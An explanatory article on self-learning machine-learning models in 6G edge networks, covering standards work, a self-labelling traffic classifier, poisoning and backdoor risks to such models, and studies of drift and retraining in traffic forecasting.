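# Self-learning AI at the edge of 6G networks: trust, security and failure modes

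## How a mobile network could learn at its edge

6G is the planned sixth generation of mobile networks, and the industry expects the first commercial launches around 2030. Its designers want machine-learning models to help run the network, for example by aiming radio beams or putting idle equipment to sleep. Many of these models would sit in base stations or in nearby computers, which is known as edge intelligence, and some would keep training on new data after an operator had switched them on. No commercial 6G network exists as of December 2026, so current knowledge of networks that learn comes from 4G and 5G data, laboratory testbeds, simulators and draft standards.

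Distance explains part of the interest in the edge. Help Net Security's *6G network design puts AI at the center* gives a target of about 0.1 milliseconds for end-to-end delay, a tenth of the 5G requirement. Light travels about 20 kilometres through glass fibre in that time, which leaves no time for computation, so a model that had to answer within the target could hardly run in a distant data centre. Most network decisions have much looser limits, and for those the case for the edge depends more on how data is handled. Letaief, Shi and colleagues (2021) argued in *Edge Artificial Intelligence for 6G* that training close to the devices protects private data and avoids the traffic of sending it to a central site.

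### One call, from phone to core

A 5G base station can transmit up to 64 narrow beams in different directions in its higher frequency bands, and the phone measures how strongly they arrive. Measuring every beam takes time, and a passenger making a video call on a tram keeps moving while the phone does so. A model can reduce the number of measurements by using the strengths of a few beams to predict which of the others would be strongest, or which beam will be strongest a fraction of a second later.

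3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, has already added support for AI on the radio link to 5G. Its overall description of the 5G radio network, *38.300v19.3.0*, lists three uses: beam management, positioning, and the prediction of channel state information (CSI). CSI describes how the radio path currently changes a signal, and it goes out of date quickly. A phone on a moving tram, for example, is somewhere else by the time its report reaches the base station, so a predictor extrapolates from past reports. 3GPP specifies that in 5G this predictor runs only on the phone's side of the link. The first model involved in a call therefore probably comes from the maker of the phone or of its chip, and the operator may know little about it.

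The base station then has to share its capacity among everyone in the cell. Its scheduler does this every millisecond or less, and a model could estimate which phones are about to have a good channel so that they are served first. The network has a little longer to decide when to pass a call to the next cell, whether to move it to a less crowded frequency (called traffic steering), and whether a neighbouring cell with only two users left could switch off part of its transmitter for the night. 3GPP lists energy saving, load balancing, mobility and network slicing (dividing one physical network into several virtual ones) as example uses of AI in base stations.

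This second group of uses can have two layouts. In one, the operator's management system trains the model and the base station only runs it. In the other, the base station does both, so the learning happens at the edge. 3GPP leaves the algorithms and models to the vendors, and base stations do not send one another figures on how well a particular model performs. If a neighbour's load forecasts are poor, a base station from another vendor would have to find that out by comparing past forecasts with the actual load.

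A base station may be connected to an edge server at the same site or in a nearby exchange building. The server runs applications that cannot tolerate delay. It can also hold models too large for the base station, or combine the training results of several base stations, but it is still a small computer compared with a data centre. SNS JU's *AI/ML Frameworks for smart networks and services*, a white paper from the European Union's 6G research programme, lists hardware capacity, latency and power as the limits on large models at such sites, and recommends compact ones.

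The call then enters the core network, which checks the subscriber's identity, keeps track of where the phone is and connects it to the internet or to the other caller. According to the wireless researcher Xingqin Lin, 3GPP added a network data analytics function to the core in Release 15, the first 5G release, and specified separate parts for training models and for running them in Release 17. The core still lacks a good supply of data from outside. 5G was built to carry users' traffic through the core without reading it. As a result, according to Samsung Research's *AI in 6G network Service and System Aspect*, the different parts of the network have no common mechanism for moving training data from phones to a training server.

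### The controllers and their clocks

In most networks today, one vendor supplies the whole base station, including its control software. O-RAN is an industry design for the radio access network (RAN), which consists of the base stations and their controllers. It splits the base station into parts that different vendors can supply and connects them through open interfaces. It also adds the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), a platform for third-party control software. The RIC comes in two versions that differ mainly in speed. The near-real-time RIC runs applications called xApps, and the non-real-time RIC runs applications called rApps.

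| Where the model runs | Time for one round of measuring and acting | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or base station | under 10 milliseconds | beam choice, scheduling |
| xApp | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | traffic steering, handover between cells, response to interference |
| rApp | 1 second or more, often minutes | power saving, policies for the xApps, retraining of models |

The middle budget is tight because it has to cover sending measurements from the base station to the controller, fetching them and running the model in the xApp, and sending the command back. A tram at 50 kilometres an hour covers 14 centimetres in 10 milliseconds. At 3.5 gigahertz, a common 5G frequency, that is more than one and a half wavelengths, and the fine pattern of the radio channel has changed by then. So even the fastest xApp cannot track the channel from moment to moment. It works with averages,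 such as the load of a cell or the typical signal quality of a phone, and the base station makes the quickest decisions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which xApps act on measurements from the base stations, rApps handle policy and orchestration over longer periods, and standard interfaces link the two controllers with the equipment under them. Because these interfaces are open, an independent developer's application can observe the network and change it. Lu and colleagues see this as a benefit, but note that applications from different developers may act on the same resources and work against each other.

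The near-real-time RIC also has a shared database that stores measurements from the base stations. Each xApp can read from it and add its own results for other xApps to use, so they don't all have to gather the same data. This also means that the data an xApp uses is only as reliable as everything else with permission to write to the database.

### Kinds of learning

The most important distinction for trust is whether training stops before the model is put into use. 3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface* (2022) draws this distinction. This technical report, TR 38.843, was begun in 2022, and its Release 18 version was issued in January 2024. Nokia's *Draft CR on Correction in AIML Term Definitions* (2024), a proposed amendment, reproduces the report's list of terms. In that list, off-line training means that a model learns from a collected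 dataset and is used afterwards. For example, an operator might use last year's records to train a model that forecasts cell load, then install it unchanged in base stations.

In on-line training, the model already in use is "(typically continuously) trained in (near) real-time with the arrival of new training samples". The same forecaster would then adjust itself every quarter of an hour, when the true load came in. In its simplest form each adjustment is one small step:

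$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \ell\big(f_{\theta_t}(x_t),\, y_t\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the latest input (recent load, say), y for the correct answer, and ℓ for the size of the model f's error. The step moves the parameters a little in the direction that would have reduced that error, and η sets how far. A large η lets the model adapt quickly as the city changes, but it also means a few bad samples can change the parameters a lot.

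3GPP calls its definition of off-line training guidance only and expects some cases not to fit it exactly. Its definition of testing is a bigger problem for on-line training, because it involves evaluating a "final" model on data that the model has not seen before. A model in on-line training has no final version. It keeps changing to keep up with drift, the change in data over time that makes a trained model less accurate, so the version running an hour after a test is not the one that passed it.

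The formula also requires the correct answer y. In ordinary supervised learning, people often label the examples, which is too slow and expensive for a base station that handles thousands of events a second. Self-supervised learning takes the answer from the data instead. For example, a CSI predictor can predict the eleventh report from the previous ten, then compare its prediction with the real report when that arrives. This works well when the network eventually receives the correct answer. It does not help with questions such as whether an encrypted stream was a game or a video call, because no later measurement settles them. To keep learning in such cases, a system has to produce its own labels by a less certain method.

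Reinforcement learning has no correct answers at all. A program tries actions, receives a score (the reward) and gradually prefers actions that lead to high scores. Formally it looks for a policy, a rule from situations to actions, that maximises the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. In traffic steering, an xApp might observe the load of five cells, move some phones from one to another, and receive a reward that rises with data speeds and falls with every dropped call. Lu and colleagues consider the method a natural fit for network control, because a good move now can cause trouble a minute later and the sum takes that into account. Their survey is equally clear about the drawback. The program learns by interaction, which on a live network means trying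 things on paying customers. Training in a simulator avoids this, but a policy that does well in the simulator may do badly on a real street.

Federated learning concerns where the training takes place. Suppose twenty base stations each have records of failed handovers and the operator wants one model that predicts such failures. Each base station trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changed parameters to an edge server, which averages them and sends the result back for another round. Letaief and colleagues write the aim as

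$$\min_{\theta} \sum_k w_k L_k(\theta; D_k)$$

in which D is the private dataset of participant k, L the model's error on it, and w the participant's weight in the average. Participants usually take several training steps between transmissions, because sending a large model over the air is expensive. The raw data never leave the base station, and 3GPP makes this part of its definition. Privacy is still not complete, since Help Net Security mentions attacks that recover information from the shared updates. The server, for its part, has no direct way to see what data lie behind an update.

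These categories overlap. iTecSpec's *4 Concepts and overview*, a copy of part of 3GPP's specification for managing AI, classifies learning separately by data, architecture and continuity, so the same model can be federated, on-line and reward-based. Self-learning, which matters most for trust, is on-line learning in which the system also makes its own labels or chooses its own trials, with little or no human help.

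### The loop of data, model, action and new data

Phones and base stations produce measurements, a model uses them to make a prediction or a choice, and the network acts on it. The action changes the network, which affects the next measurements. In offline training, a person collects the measurements into a dataset and decides when to retrain the model, while online learning updates the model from new measurements without that person's involvement.

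Errors can enter at the first step. iTecSpec's *6 AI/ML management use cases and requirements*, from the same 3GPP specification, mentions noisy measurements and records that arrive late or go missing when a link fails. Missing records are a greater concern than noisy ones. Noise tends to average out, but links fail mostly when conditions are bad, so a dataset with gaps will make the network look better than it is.

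The model adds its own errors, and many models give no measure of confidence in their predictions. SNS JU's white paper describes such models as unsuitable for autonomous decisions under uncertainty and calls for predictions that include a confidence measure. A network could then reserve extra capacity when confidence in a congestion forecast was low and save more power when it was high.

Acting on a forecast can also spoil the evidence for whether it was right. Suppose a model forecasts that a cell will be congested at six in the evening. The network moves traffic elsewhere, and at six the cell is half empty. The forecast was good but looks wrong, and a model that trains on the outcome will learn to expect no congestion at six. A draft 3GPP text for the analytics function in the core addresses this with a feedback message, which lets whoever used a forecast report having acted on it in a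 way that "may or may not affect the ground truth data". The message is a useful warning, but neither it nor anything else in the loop recovers what would have happened without the action. Power saving has a more severe form of the same problem, since a cell that is switched off takes no measurements that could show it should have stayed on.

An attacker can use the same routes into the system. Someone with a transmitter near the base station can disturb the signal the network measures. A compromised phone can send false reports, a malicious xApp with write access can alter the shared database, and a dishonest participant in federated learning can send a false update. A supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, can tamper with a model before the operator installs it.

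The effect of false data depends on whether they reach a model in use or a model in training. An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model so that it makes a wrong decision, without changing the model itself. A poisoning attack corrupts training data or model updates so that the model learns the wrong thing and keeps making mistakes after the attack ends. A backdoor attack is usually a form of poisoning with a narrower aim. The model behaves normally on ordinary input, and so passes ordinary tests, but gives the attacker's chosen output whenever a trigger pattern appears.

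On-line learning makes evasion and poisoning harder to separate. The update formula uses the input x for both the decision and the training step, so a false measurement that misleads the model today may also affect its later decisions. An attacker on an off-line model has to reach the dataset before the training run, whereas an attacker on an on-line model can try to corrupt the training for as long as the model is in service. However, clean data that arrive later may undo a small corruption, which a frozen model would keep until it is replaced.

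### Where 6G stands in late 2026

Two bodies set the timetable for 6G. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, decides what counts as 6G, which it officially calls IMT-2030. 3GPP develops the technology that the industry will submit to the ITU. The ITU published its framework for IMT-2030, Recommendation M.2160, in 2023 and has now completed the preparatory work. According to Báo Mới's *ITU chốt lộ trình 6G và nhận đề xuất công nghệ*, a Vietnamese report of October 2026, the ITU will accept candidate technologies from early 2027 to early 2029 and plans to finish the formal recommendation in mid-2030.

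3GPP works in numbered releases. Its 6G work in Release 20 consists of studies, which compare options but are not binding. IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* counted 14 studies in progress in June 2026. TelecomTV's *First 6G RAN study approved* reports that 3GPP completed the first one, on radio scenarios and requirements, that same month. Several groups share responsibility for AI on the radio side. According to the wireless research firm Ofinno, one group leads on predicting radio measurements, another on predicting the movement of phones between cells, and a third on managing radio resources with AI. Release 21 will contain the first binding 6G specifications. FirstNet, the US public-safety network authority, gives March 2027 as the date for fixing the requirements, June 2028 for the architecture and December 2028 for the protocols.

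Many questions remain open even in ordinary radio engineering. IEEE ComSoc's *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting* (2026) reported, before 3GPP's plenary of 7 to 10 December in Boston, that NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators, still lacked the evidence from vendors to judge how well 5G and 6G could share frequencies on existing radios.

The place of AI in the core network is more contested. In February 2026 3GPP had 48 company contributions on the subject to merge. Kheirkhah (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Connectivity*, a presentation for the operators' trade body GSMA, sorted the proposals into three positions:

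- AI inside existing network functions. The functions that already set up sessions and apply policies would contain models of their own. Samsung and AT&T proposed a version in which they also exchange predictions and model parameters.
- A separate AI domain. All AI would run in its own part of the core, and a translator function would connect it to the conventional part, which stays deterministic and free of AI.
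- An agent-based core. New functions would receive an intent, a statement of what the network should achieve, break it into goals, plan the steps and call the existing functions as tools.

At a meeting in May 2026, 3GPP approved the last two for parallel study. ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core* shows that support divides roughly by region. Huawei, ZTE and the Chinese operators support the agent-based core, along with some Korean and Indian organisations. Nokia, Ericsson, Apple, Google, Nvidia and large American and European operators, by then including AT&T, prefer the separate domain. SK Telecom signed both proposals. ABI Research thinks 3GPP will most likely specify both and leave the choice to operators and vendors.

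Kheirkhah identifies a technical drawback in each design. A separate domain needs new interfaces, which may complicate the system. Models inside the core's existing functions would be a poor fit for its present methods of registering and finding functions, which suit deterministic software better than agents that pursue goals. The separate domain has an advantage for trust because every change a model proposes must pass through the translator, which provides a single place to monitor changes that the other design lacks.

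Cost also favours evolving the existing core. Seventeen large operators asked for an affordable upgrade path before 3GPP's September plenary, according to Báo Mới's *Tiêu chuẩn 6G toàn cầu trước nguy cơ chia rẽ*. Brown and Brown (2026), in *AI Native 6G System Architecture*, an analysis for the research firm Omdia, see a strong technical case for an all-new core. But they expect early deployments between 2029 and 2031 to use an evolved 5G core with an AI domain added, because no serious operator will risk its network's availability. They had expected critical decisions at the September plenary, but on 20 October *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* (Tomás, 2026) still described all three options as under study.

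The camps do agree that every action AI initiates in the core must pass through a control that belongs to the operator, whichever architecture is chosen. As Kheirkhah describes the principle, operators could configure and override AI for a whole domain, for the network or for a single function, fall back to conventional methods when a model performs badly, and run a 6G core with no AI at all. This control can stop an action that somebody recognises as bad, but it does not show whether the model learned from trustworthy data. 3GPP is studying model training and monitoring separately.

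## A traffic classifier that labels its own data: the campus shuttle experiment

For some tasks, such as classifying encrypted traffic, a model that keeps learning has to make its own labels. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to do this in *Towards Self-learning Edge Intelligence in 6G* and tried it on data from a university's shuttle buses. They describe the paper as the first survey of self-learning for 6G.

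One reason for the proposal was the shortage of labels. Labelling by hand is slow, and a labelled dataset from one district may be of little use in another, because the data depend on the location, the radio frequency, the movement of users and the equipment. New services make this worse, since a supervised classifier has to know every pattern in advance. Another reason was limited computing power. Learning algorithms often need more storage and processing than wireless equipment has, so the proposal divides the training among several edge servers, each with a subset of the data.

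### How the labels arise

The method builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into synthetic data, and a discriminator estimates whether a sample is real or synthetic. As each adapts to the other, the synthetic data come to resemble the real data. However, the generator in an ordinary GAN often imitates only one part of the data, such as the traffic of a single popular service, because this can be enough to fool the discriminator.

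Xiao and colleagues therefore use several generators and add a classifier that predicts which generator made each synthetic sample. Training rewards the generators for producing samples that the discriminator mistakes for real traffic and that the classifier can trace to the right generator. If two generators both imitate video calls, the classifier struggles to tell them apart, so training pushes one of them to imitate other traffic. If this works, each generator ends up imitating one service. The system can then automatically label each synthetic sample with the number of the generator that made it. A neural network trained on these labelled samples sorts the real traffic.

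The follow-up, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Traffic Synthesis and Classification in Edge Networks*, gives the training objective in symbols. For M generators working with one local dataset, it is

$$\min_{G,\,C}\;\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G_m(z))\big)\big] - \lambda\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log C_m(G_m(z))\big]$$

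Here x is a sample of real traffic, z is random noise, and 𝔼 denotes an average. D(x) is the probability the discriminator assigns to x being real, so the first term is high when the discriminator gives real traffic a high probability. The second term is high when it gives a low probability to the synthetic sample that generator m makes from z. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise both terms and the generators to lower the second. In the third term, C with the index m is the probability that the classifier assigns to the right generator. Training adjusts both the classifier and the generators to make this term small, which happens when that probability is high. The weight π is the share of synthetic samples that come from generator m, and λ sets how much being distinguishable matters relative to being realistic.

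With an ideal discriminator and classifier, the generators' task reduces to minimising

$$2\,\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{data}}\,\|\,P_{\text{model}}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}_{\pi}(P_{G_1},\dots,P_{G_M})$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The first part pulls the combined synthetic traffic towards the real mixture, and the second pushes the generators away from one another.

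The proof that each generator settles on one service depends on the strong assumption that no two services can produce the same sample. Two chat applications that send short encrypted packets would hardly meet this condition, and where it fails, Xiao and colleagues treat the theorem as an upper limit on performance. The objective also doesn't refer to services, so the generators divide the data wherever it divides most cleanly, which in a mobile network could be between phones with good and bad reception.

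### Six shuttles and two services

In the 2020 test, six campus shuttles used a 5G network to reach two edge servers and a commercial cloud data centre, and a smartphone app recorded the delays. The measurements were real, but Xiao and colleagues simulated the two services. One used only the nearest edge server, and the other split its computing equally between the edge and the cloud. A vehicle could observe only the total delay, not which computer had caused it. One discriminator and two generators had to separate the services. The researchers treated the second service as newly launched and varied how many of its samples they mixed in.

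The researchers scored the result with the Rand index, the fraction of sample pairs that the system correctly grouped together or kept apart. The index approached its maximum of 1 even with only a limited number of samples from the new service. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between synthetic and real data became small for both services, so the generators had learned to imitate the two delay patterns.

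The result is good, but the problem was easy. The system had two generators for two services, whereas an operator does not know how many unknown services a network carries. The Rand index can also be high when a system fails to separate a rare service. If 95 percent of the samples belong to one service, a system that puts everything into a single group still scores about 0.90.

The 2023 test was harder. It used packets from ten services in a public dataset, including email, file transfer, Skype and YouTube, divided among six simulated edge servers. The Rand index was 0.89, numerically close to the shuttle result, but sorting ten equally common services at random would already score 0.82. With groups matched to services in the way that maximized accuracy, the new method scored 0.58. This was a clear improvement on the 0.40 reached by the best of the older clustering methods, but about four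 packets in ten were still in the wrong group. Each training round took about 34 seconds, or roughly half an hour for 50 rounds, with a workstation graphics processor standing in for each edge server.

The classifier helped with rare traffic. Without it, one version of the system generated less than 0.02 percent of its synthetic samples for one of the file-transfer services. Adding the classifier spread the samples fairly evenly across the services. But too large a λ can push the generators towards differences that real traffic does not have, and Xiao and colleagues left the choice of λ for later work.

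Accuracy figures in this field warrant some caution. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites evidence that splitting datasets packet by packet let information leak between training and testing, which inflated the accuracy of some earlier classifiers.

Neither test included an attacker or a long period of operation in which services came and went. Neither test let the network act on the classifications and then learn from the results, as a closed control loop would. Xiao and colleagues themselves wrote in 2020 that no effective protection existed against many attacks on data, including evasion and poisoning.

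### How a labelling error feeds itself

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 flows, where a flow is the packets of one connection. Of these, 950 belong to a common service and 50 to a rare one, such as remote patient monitoring. The classifier labels all the common flows correctly but mislabels 40 of the rare ones as common. If the operator retrains it on these labels, the training set will contain 990 "common" examples, 40 of them wrong, and only 10 rare ones. Four times as many rare flows will have the wrong label as the right one, so the retrained classifier will probably recognise fewer of them.

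Accuracy and the Rand index are still high, at 96 percent and 0.92, even though the classifier has missed 80 percent of the rare service. The operator could not calculate either score without correct labels. The operator would see the rare service's share of traffic fall from 5 percent to 1 percent, which looks like a fall in demand. If the network then reserved less capacity for the service, its quality would drop, some users might give up on it, and demand really would fall.

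The shuttle architecture avoids the problem at first because its labels are attached to synthetic data of known origin. But Xiao and colleagues expect the trained classifier to label real traffic as it arrives, and the error could begin as soon as those labels are used for training.

The best evidence that this happens outside worked examples comes from malware detection, where the rare class is malicious software. In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues studied DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updates itself with its own labels. According to *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), the study found that the detector's performance collapsed suddenly once the test data contained a realistic proportion of malware, an effect known as self-poisoning. An improved version, DroidEvolver++, still deteriorated quickly when it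 had only its own labels to learn from.

Alam and colleagues then compared several approaches on Android apps from 2013 to 2018, about 7 percent of them malicious. The scores below are F1 scores, which account for both missed malware and false alarms, with a maximum of 100.

| Approach | F1 score |
|---|---|
| DroidEvolver++, updated with its own labels | 42.3 |
| Neural network, never updated | 57.0 |
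| Same network with ADAPT, updated with its own labels | 76.8 |
| Same network, updated with correct labels | 89.0 |

Self-labelling can therefore be much better or much worse than leaving a model alone, depending in good part on which labels the system accepts. ADAPT, Alam and colleagues' method, sets separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless apps, because drift lowers a model's confidence about malware more. It also trains on blends of examples to make the model's confidence more realistic. Insomnia, another self-labelling method in the comparison, came from network intrusion detection. It held up for about two years of test data and then declined sharply, a failure that a test as short as the shuttle experiment could not have revealed.

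Thresholds can also favour rare classes directly. *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026) describes a system for labelling regions of images that requires more confidence for classes it predicts too often and less for classes it has learned poorly. The system found 86 percent of the rare-class material, compared with 76 or 77 percent when it used only one of its two adjustment signals. But one of those signals compares the predictions with each class's frequency in a labelled dataset, and an operator has no such figure for a service that nobody has identified yet.

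### Poison that needs no label

The errors so far have been accidental, but Carlini (2021) showed in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that an attacker can cause them deliberately. In semi-supervised learning, a model starts from a few labelled examples, predicts labels for a much larger unlabelled set and trains on those predictions. The attacker could add images to the unlabelled set but could not label anything or change the model directly. The model's predictions spread a wrong label from one image to the next until it reached the image the attacker had chosen.

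When the added images made up 0.1 percent of the unlabelled data, 67 percent of the attacks succeeded, and at 0.5 percent, 91 percent did. Each combination of method and dataset was attacked only eight times, so the averages are more reliable than the individual results. The more accurate training methods were also easier to poison, probably because they extract more from unlabelled data. Adding labels often reduced the number of successful attacks, but not always. When the number of labels rose from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks on one method fell from five in eight to one in eight, while the most accurate method stayed at seven in eight.

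Later work extended the threat to backdoors, which stay inactive until a trigger appears. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, report that attackers who poison only a tiny part of the unlabelled data can control up to 90 percent of a model's outputs. Their defence cut the average success rate of such attacks from 84.7 to 1.8 percent. However, it relies partly on blurring images, and blurring an encrypted packet would destroy it. The defence also assumes the small labelled set is clean.

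The shuttle system has no labelled set. The closest study in this respect is *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), which poisoned models that group images without labels. These models learn by treating altered copies of one image as alike, so a trigger that survives the alterations becomes one of the features the model uses to group images. The groups looked largely normal on clean images but became badly distorted when the trigger was present. Retraining a second model from the first with a little clean data reduced the effect but did not remove it. A GAN learns differently, so the attack might not carry over unchanged.

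There is less evidence from network traffic. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) describes a poisoning attack on an intrusion detector in which the attacker alters harmless, correctly labelled packets, but that detector learns from labelled data. A mobile operator still has reason to worry about models that learn from unlabelled traffic, because anyone with a phone can send traffic through the network, and an attacker may not need to break into anything to add to the training data.

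### Trusted examples and human review

An operator could counter both accidental and deliberate errors with a small set of examples whose labels it trusts. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) used 22 verified images, 20 clean and 2 poisoned, to filter a training set of 50,000. Against attacks without triggers, the method found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and cut the attacker's success rate to at most 5 percent. It worked less well against backdoors, where between 13 and 46 percent of attacks still succeeded. How evenly the clean examples covered the classes mattered more than how many there were. When coverage was uneven, the method threw out roughly 1,500 to 2,200 good images instead of about 200.

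For traffic, even coverage means the trusted set must include the rare services. An operator could obtain examples by running known applications on its own test phones, which gives correct labels without anyone inspecting a packet. If it kept these flows out of training and checked each service separately after every update, it would see at once that the classifier recognised only 10 of 50 patient-monitoring flows. The trusted set must also stay free of poisoned data. Han and colleagues cite a study of five defences that rely on trusted data, all of which failed when less than 1 percent of that data was poisoned.

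Test phones cannot supply examples of a service that the operator has never heard of, so a person has to examine any new group of flows. Carlini points out that reviewing every flow would remove the reason for learning without labels, but naming one new group is far less work than labelling thousands of flows. The operator could also forbid the network to change its settings for a new group until someone had approved the group. The reviewer would be much better at recognising a new service than at finding poisoned examples. In an experiment that Han and colleagues cite, professional inspectors missed more than 86 percent of subtly altered images, and encrypted traffic gives a person even less to look at. Carlini had more success with an automatic check that tracked how examples influenced one another during training and separated all the poisoned ones in his tests. The check roughly doubles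 the training time, which is a significant burden on a small edge server, and he expected future attacks to defeat it.

Reviewing new groups also fails to catch the error in the worked example, because the 40 mislabelled flows never form a new group and so no reviewer is asked about them.

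## Models that go out of date: traffic forecasting and channel prediction

An operator can check a traffic forecast against the traffic it later measures, so the forecasting model does not have to make its own labels. The model can still go wrong without any attacker, because the network and its users keep changing. *LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021) measured this drift in more than four years of records from a large US operator's 4G network. Three of the eight researchers worked at Verizon, and the study appeared at the networking conference CoNEXT in 2023.

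### Four years of records from one city

Each record contains 224 indicators for one base station on one day. The records run from January 2018 to March 2022 and cover a large city, its suburbs and the surrounding countryside. One dataset has the same 412 base stations throughout, and another grows to 898 as the operator adds equipment. The researchers trained models to forecast six of the indicators, including data volume, the rate of dropped calls and the gaps in voice calls. The forecasts were for 180 days ahead, because an operator needs at least that long to plan and install new capacity.

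Liu and colleagues first trained models on data up to July 2018 and left them unchanged. The error in their data volume forecasts jumped in April 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown, and returned to normal later that year. It then rose slowly from March 2021 to a peak around January 2022. Every type of model they tried, from decision trees to neural networks, followed this pattern. More training data did not prevent it. A model trained on two weeks of data did about as well as one trained on a year, and training it was 18 times faster.

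During the lockdown, the model overestimated mobile traffic, probably because people at home were using their fixed broadband. An operator that relied on its forecasts might have built capacity that nobody needed. More frequent retraining could not have prevented the earliest errors, because a forecast for April 2020 used measurements from October 2019, and nothing in those measurements pointed to a lockdown.

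Problems with data can also look like drift. The error in forecasting the peak number of users rose in the second half of 2019, a period for which some data had been lost. Liu and colleagues also list changes in how an indicator is defined as a cause of drift, so a forecast can get worse even when actual network use has not changed.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

The lockdown is an example of sudden drift, and the slow rise in error during 2021 is an example of gradual drift. In recurring drift, earlier conditions return. When Liu and colleagues investigated an alarm from early 2022, they found that most of the largest errors came from suburban base stations, where people's movements had changed after the winter break. The break happens every year, so a model that had kept what it learned the previous January might have made smaller errors.

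*Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of drift, or change in the data. In virtual drift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes but the relation between inputs and answers, P(y|x), stays the same, as when a new housing estate fills a quiet cell with ordinary users. In real drift, the relation itself changes, as when a new video app doubles the data that each user consumes.

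An operator can detect virtual drift from the inputs alone. The 2023 paper uses the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up how far incoming values stray from their running average and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. This test could miss the video app, since the number of users and their locations might look normal. To find real drift, the operator has to compare forecasts with outcomes. With a 180-day forecast, the operator may have acted on half a year of bad forecasts by the time the first error appears.

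### When retraining helps and when it hurts

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model at regular intervals. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the model every 7 to 365 days with a new one trained on the latest 14 days of data. They compared its average error E with that of the model that was never updated:

$$\Delta = \frac{E_{\text{retrained}} - E_{\text{static}}}{E_{\text{static}}} \times 100\%$$

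A negative value means that retraining reduced the error. These are the results for three of the six indicators in the growing network:

| Time between retrainings | Number of retrainings | Data volume | Dropped calls | Gaps in voice calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 169 | −40.3% | +47.8% | −0.4% |
| 30 days | 39 | −30.7% | −0.8% | +2.8% |
| 90 days | 13 | −16.8% | +7.9% | +42.2% |
| 180 days | 6 | −12.2% | −4.2% | +76.3% |
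| 365 days | 3 | −2.3% | −6.0% | +6.1% |

More retraining always improved forecasts of data volume, but weekly retraining made forecasts of dropped calls much worse than no retraining at all. Dropped calls and voice gaps come in bursts, so a two-week sample may contain a rare burst or miss it, and each new model then learns from two weeks that aren't typical. An operator that tuned its retraining schedule on data volume and applied it to every model would make some of them worse.

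An operator could instead retrain only when a test detects drift. In O-RAN, the non-real-time RIC supervises the xApps and decides when their models need retraining, according to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026). The same survey describes 3GPP policies under which poor performance triggers retraining automatically. But retraining in response to drift can increase a model's error. In the US data, retraining a decision-tree model after each alarm raised its error on voice gaps by 44.6 percent on the 412 fixed base stations, but lowered it by 13.2 percent in the growing network.

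Liu and colleagues' method, LEAF, chooses the training data more carefully. After an alarm, it shuffles the values of each input to find which ones the model depends on most. It groups related inputs, picks one from each group, and calculates the model's error separately for low, medium and high values of each chosen input. It then discards part of the old training set where the errors are large, keeps the old samples that are still useful, and adds extra samples from the conditions that the model predicts badly.

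The benefit depended heavily on the indicator. For data volume on the fixed base stations, LEAF reduced the decision-tree model's error by 32.7 percent, barely more than the 31.8 percent from retraining after each alarm. For voice gaps, it turned the 44.6 percent increase into a 6.2 percent reduction. For dropped calls, it needed 9 retrainings, compared with 39 on a monthly schedule.

In Liu and colleagues' own results, LEAF increased one neural network's error by 2.7 percent for data volume and 4.2 percent for successful connections, although they write that it reduced the error for every model. For voice gaps in the growing network, simple retraining after each alarm did slightly better than the best version of LEAF. They also set LEAF's thresholds to suit this dataset, so another operator should expect somewhat weaker results until it tunes them itself.

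*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared monthly retraining with retraining after a drift alarm for forecasts of computing capacity. Retraining after an alarm saved time and was usually about as accurate. For some series, monthly retraining was clearly more accurate, apparently because the first retraining after an alarm came so soon after the change that the training data contained too little of the new pattern.

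*Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) describes a forecaster that learns continuously. It normally makes small adjustments, but switches to large ones when a statistical test shows that recent errors no longer fit the distribution seen in training. This should shorten the period of bad forecasts after a lockdown begins or a new motorway opens. But a broken sensor also produces unusual errors, and the model would then make large adjustments based on faulty data.

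### How new training erases old skills

A model can forget during retraining because each update reduces the error on the new data, and nothing in the update protects what the model knew before. Suppose a very simple forecaster stores one number for a cell's daily traffic and closes a tenth of the gap to the measured value every day:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.1\,(y_t - \theta_t)$$

The cell normally carries 100 units a day, and a lockdown cuts this to 40. After 30 days the forecast has fallen to 42.5, as the operator wants. Three weeks after the lockdown ends and traffic returns to 100, the forecast is still about 6 percent too low, because the model has had to relearn the normal traffic level it had learned before the lockdown.

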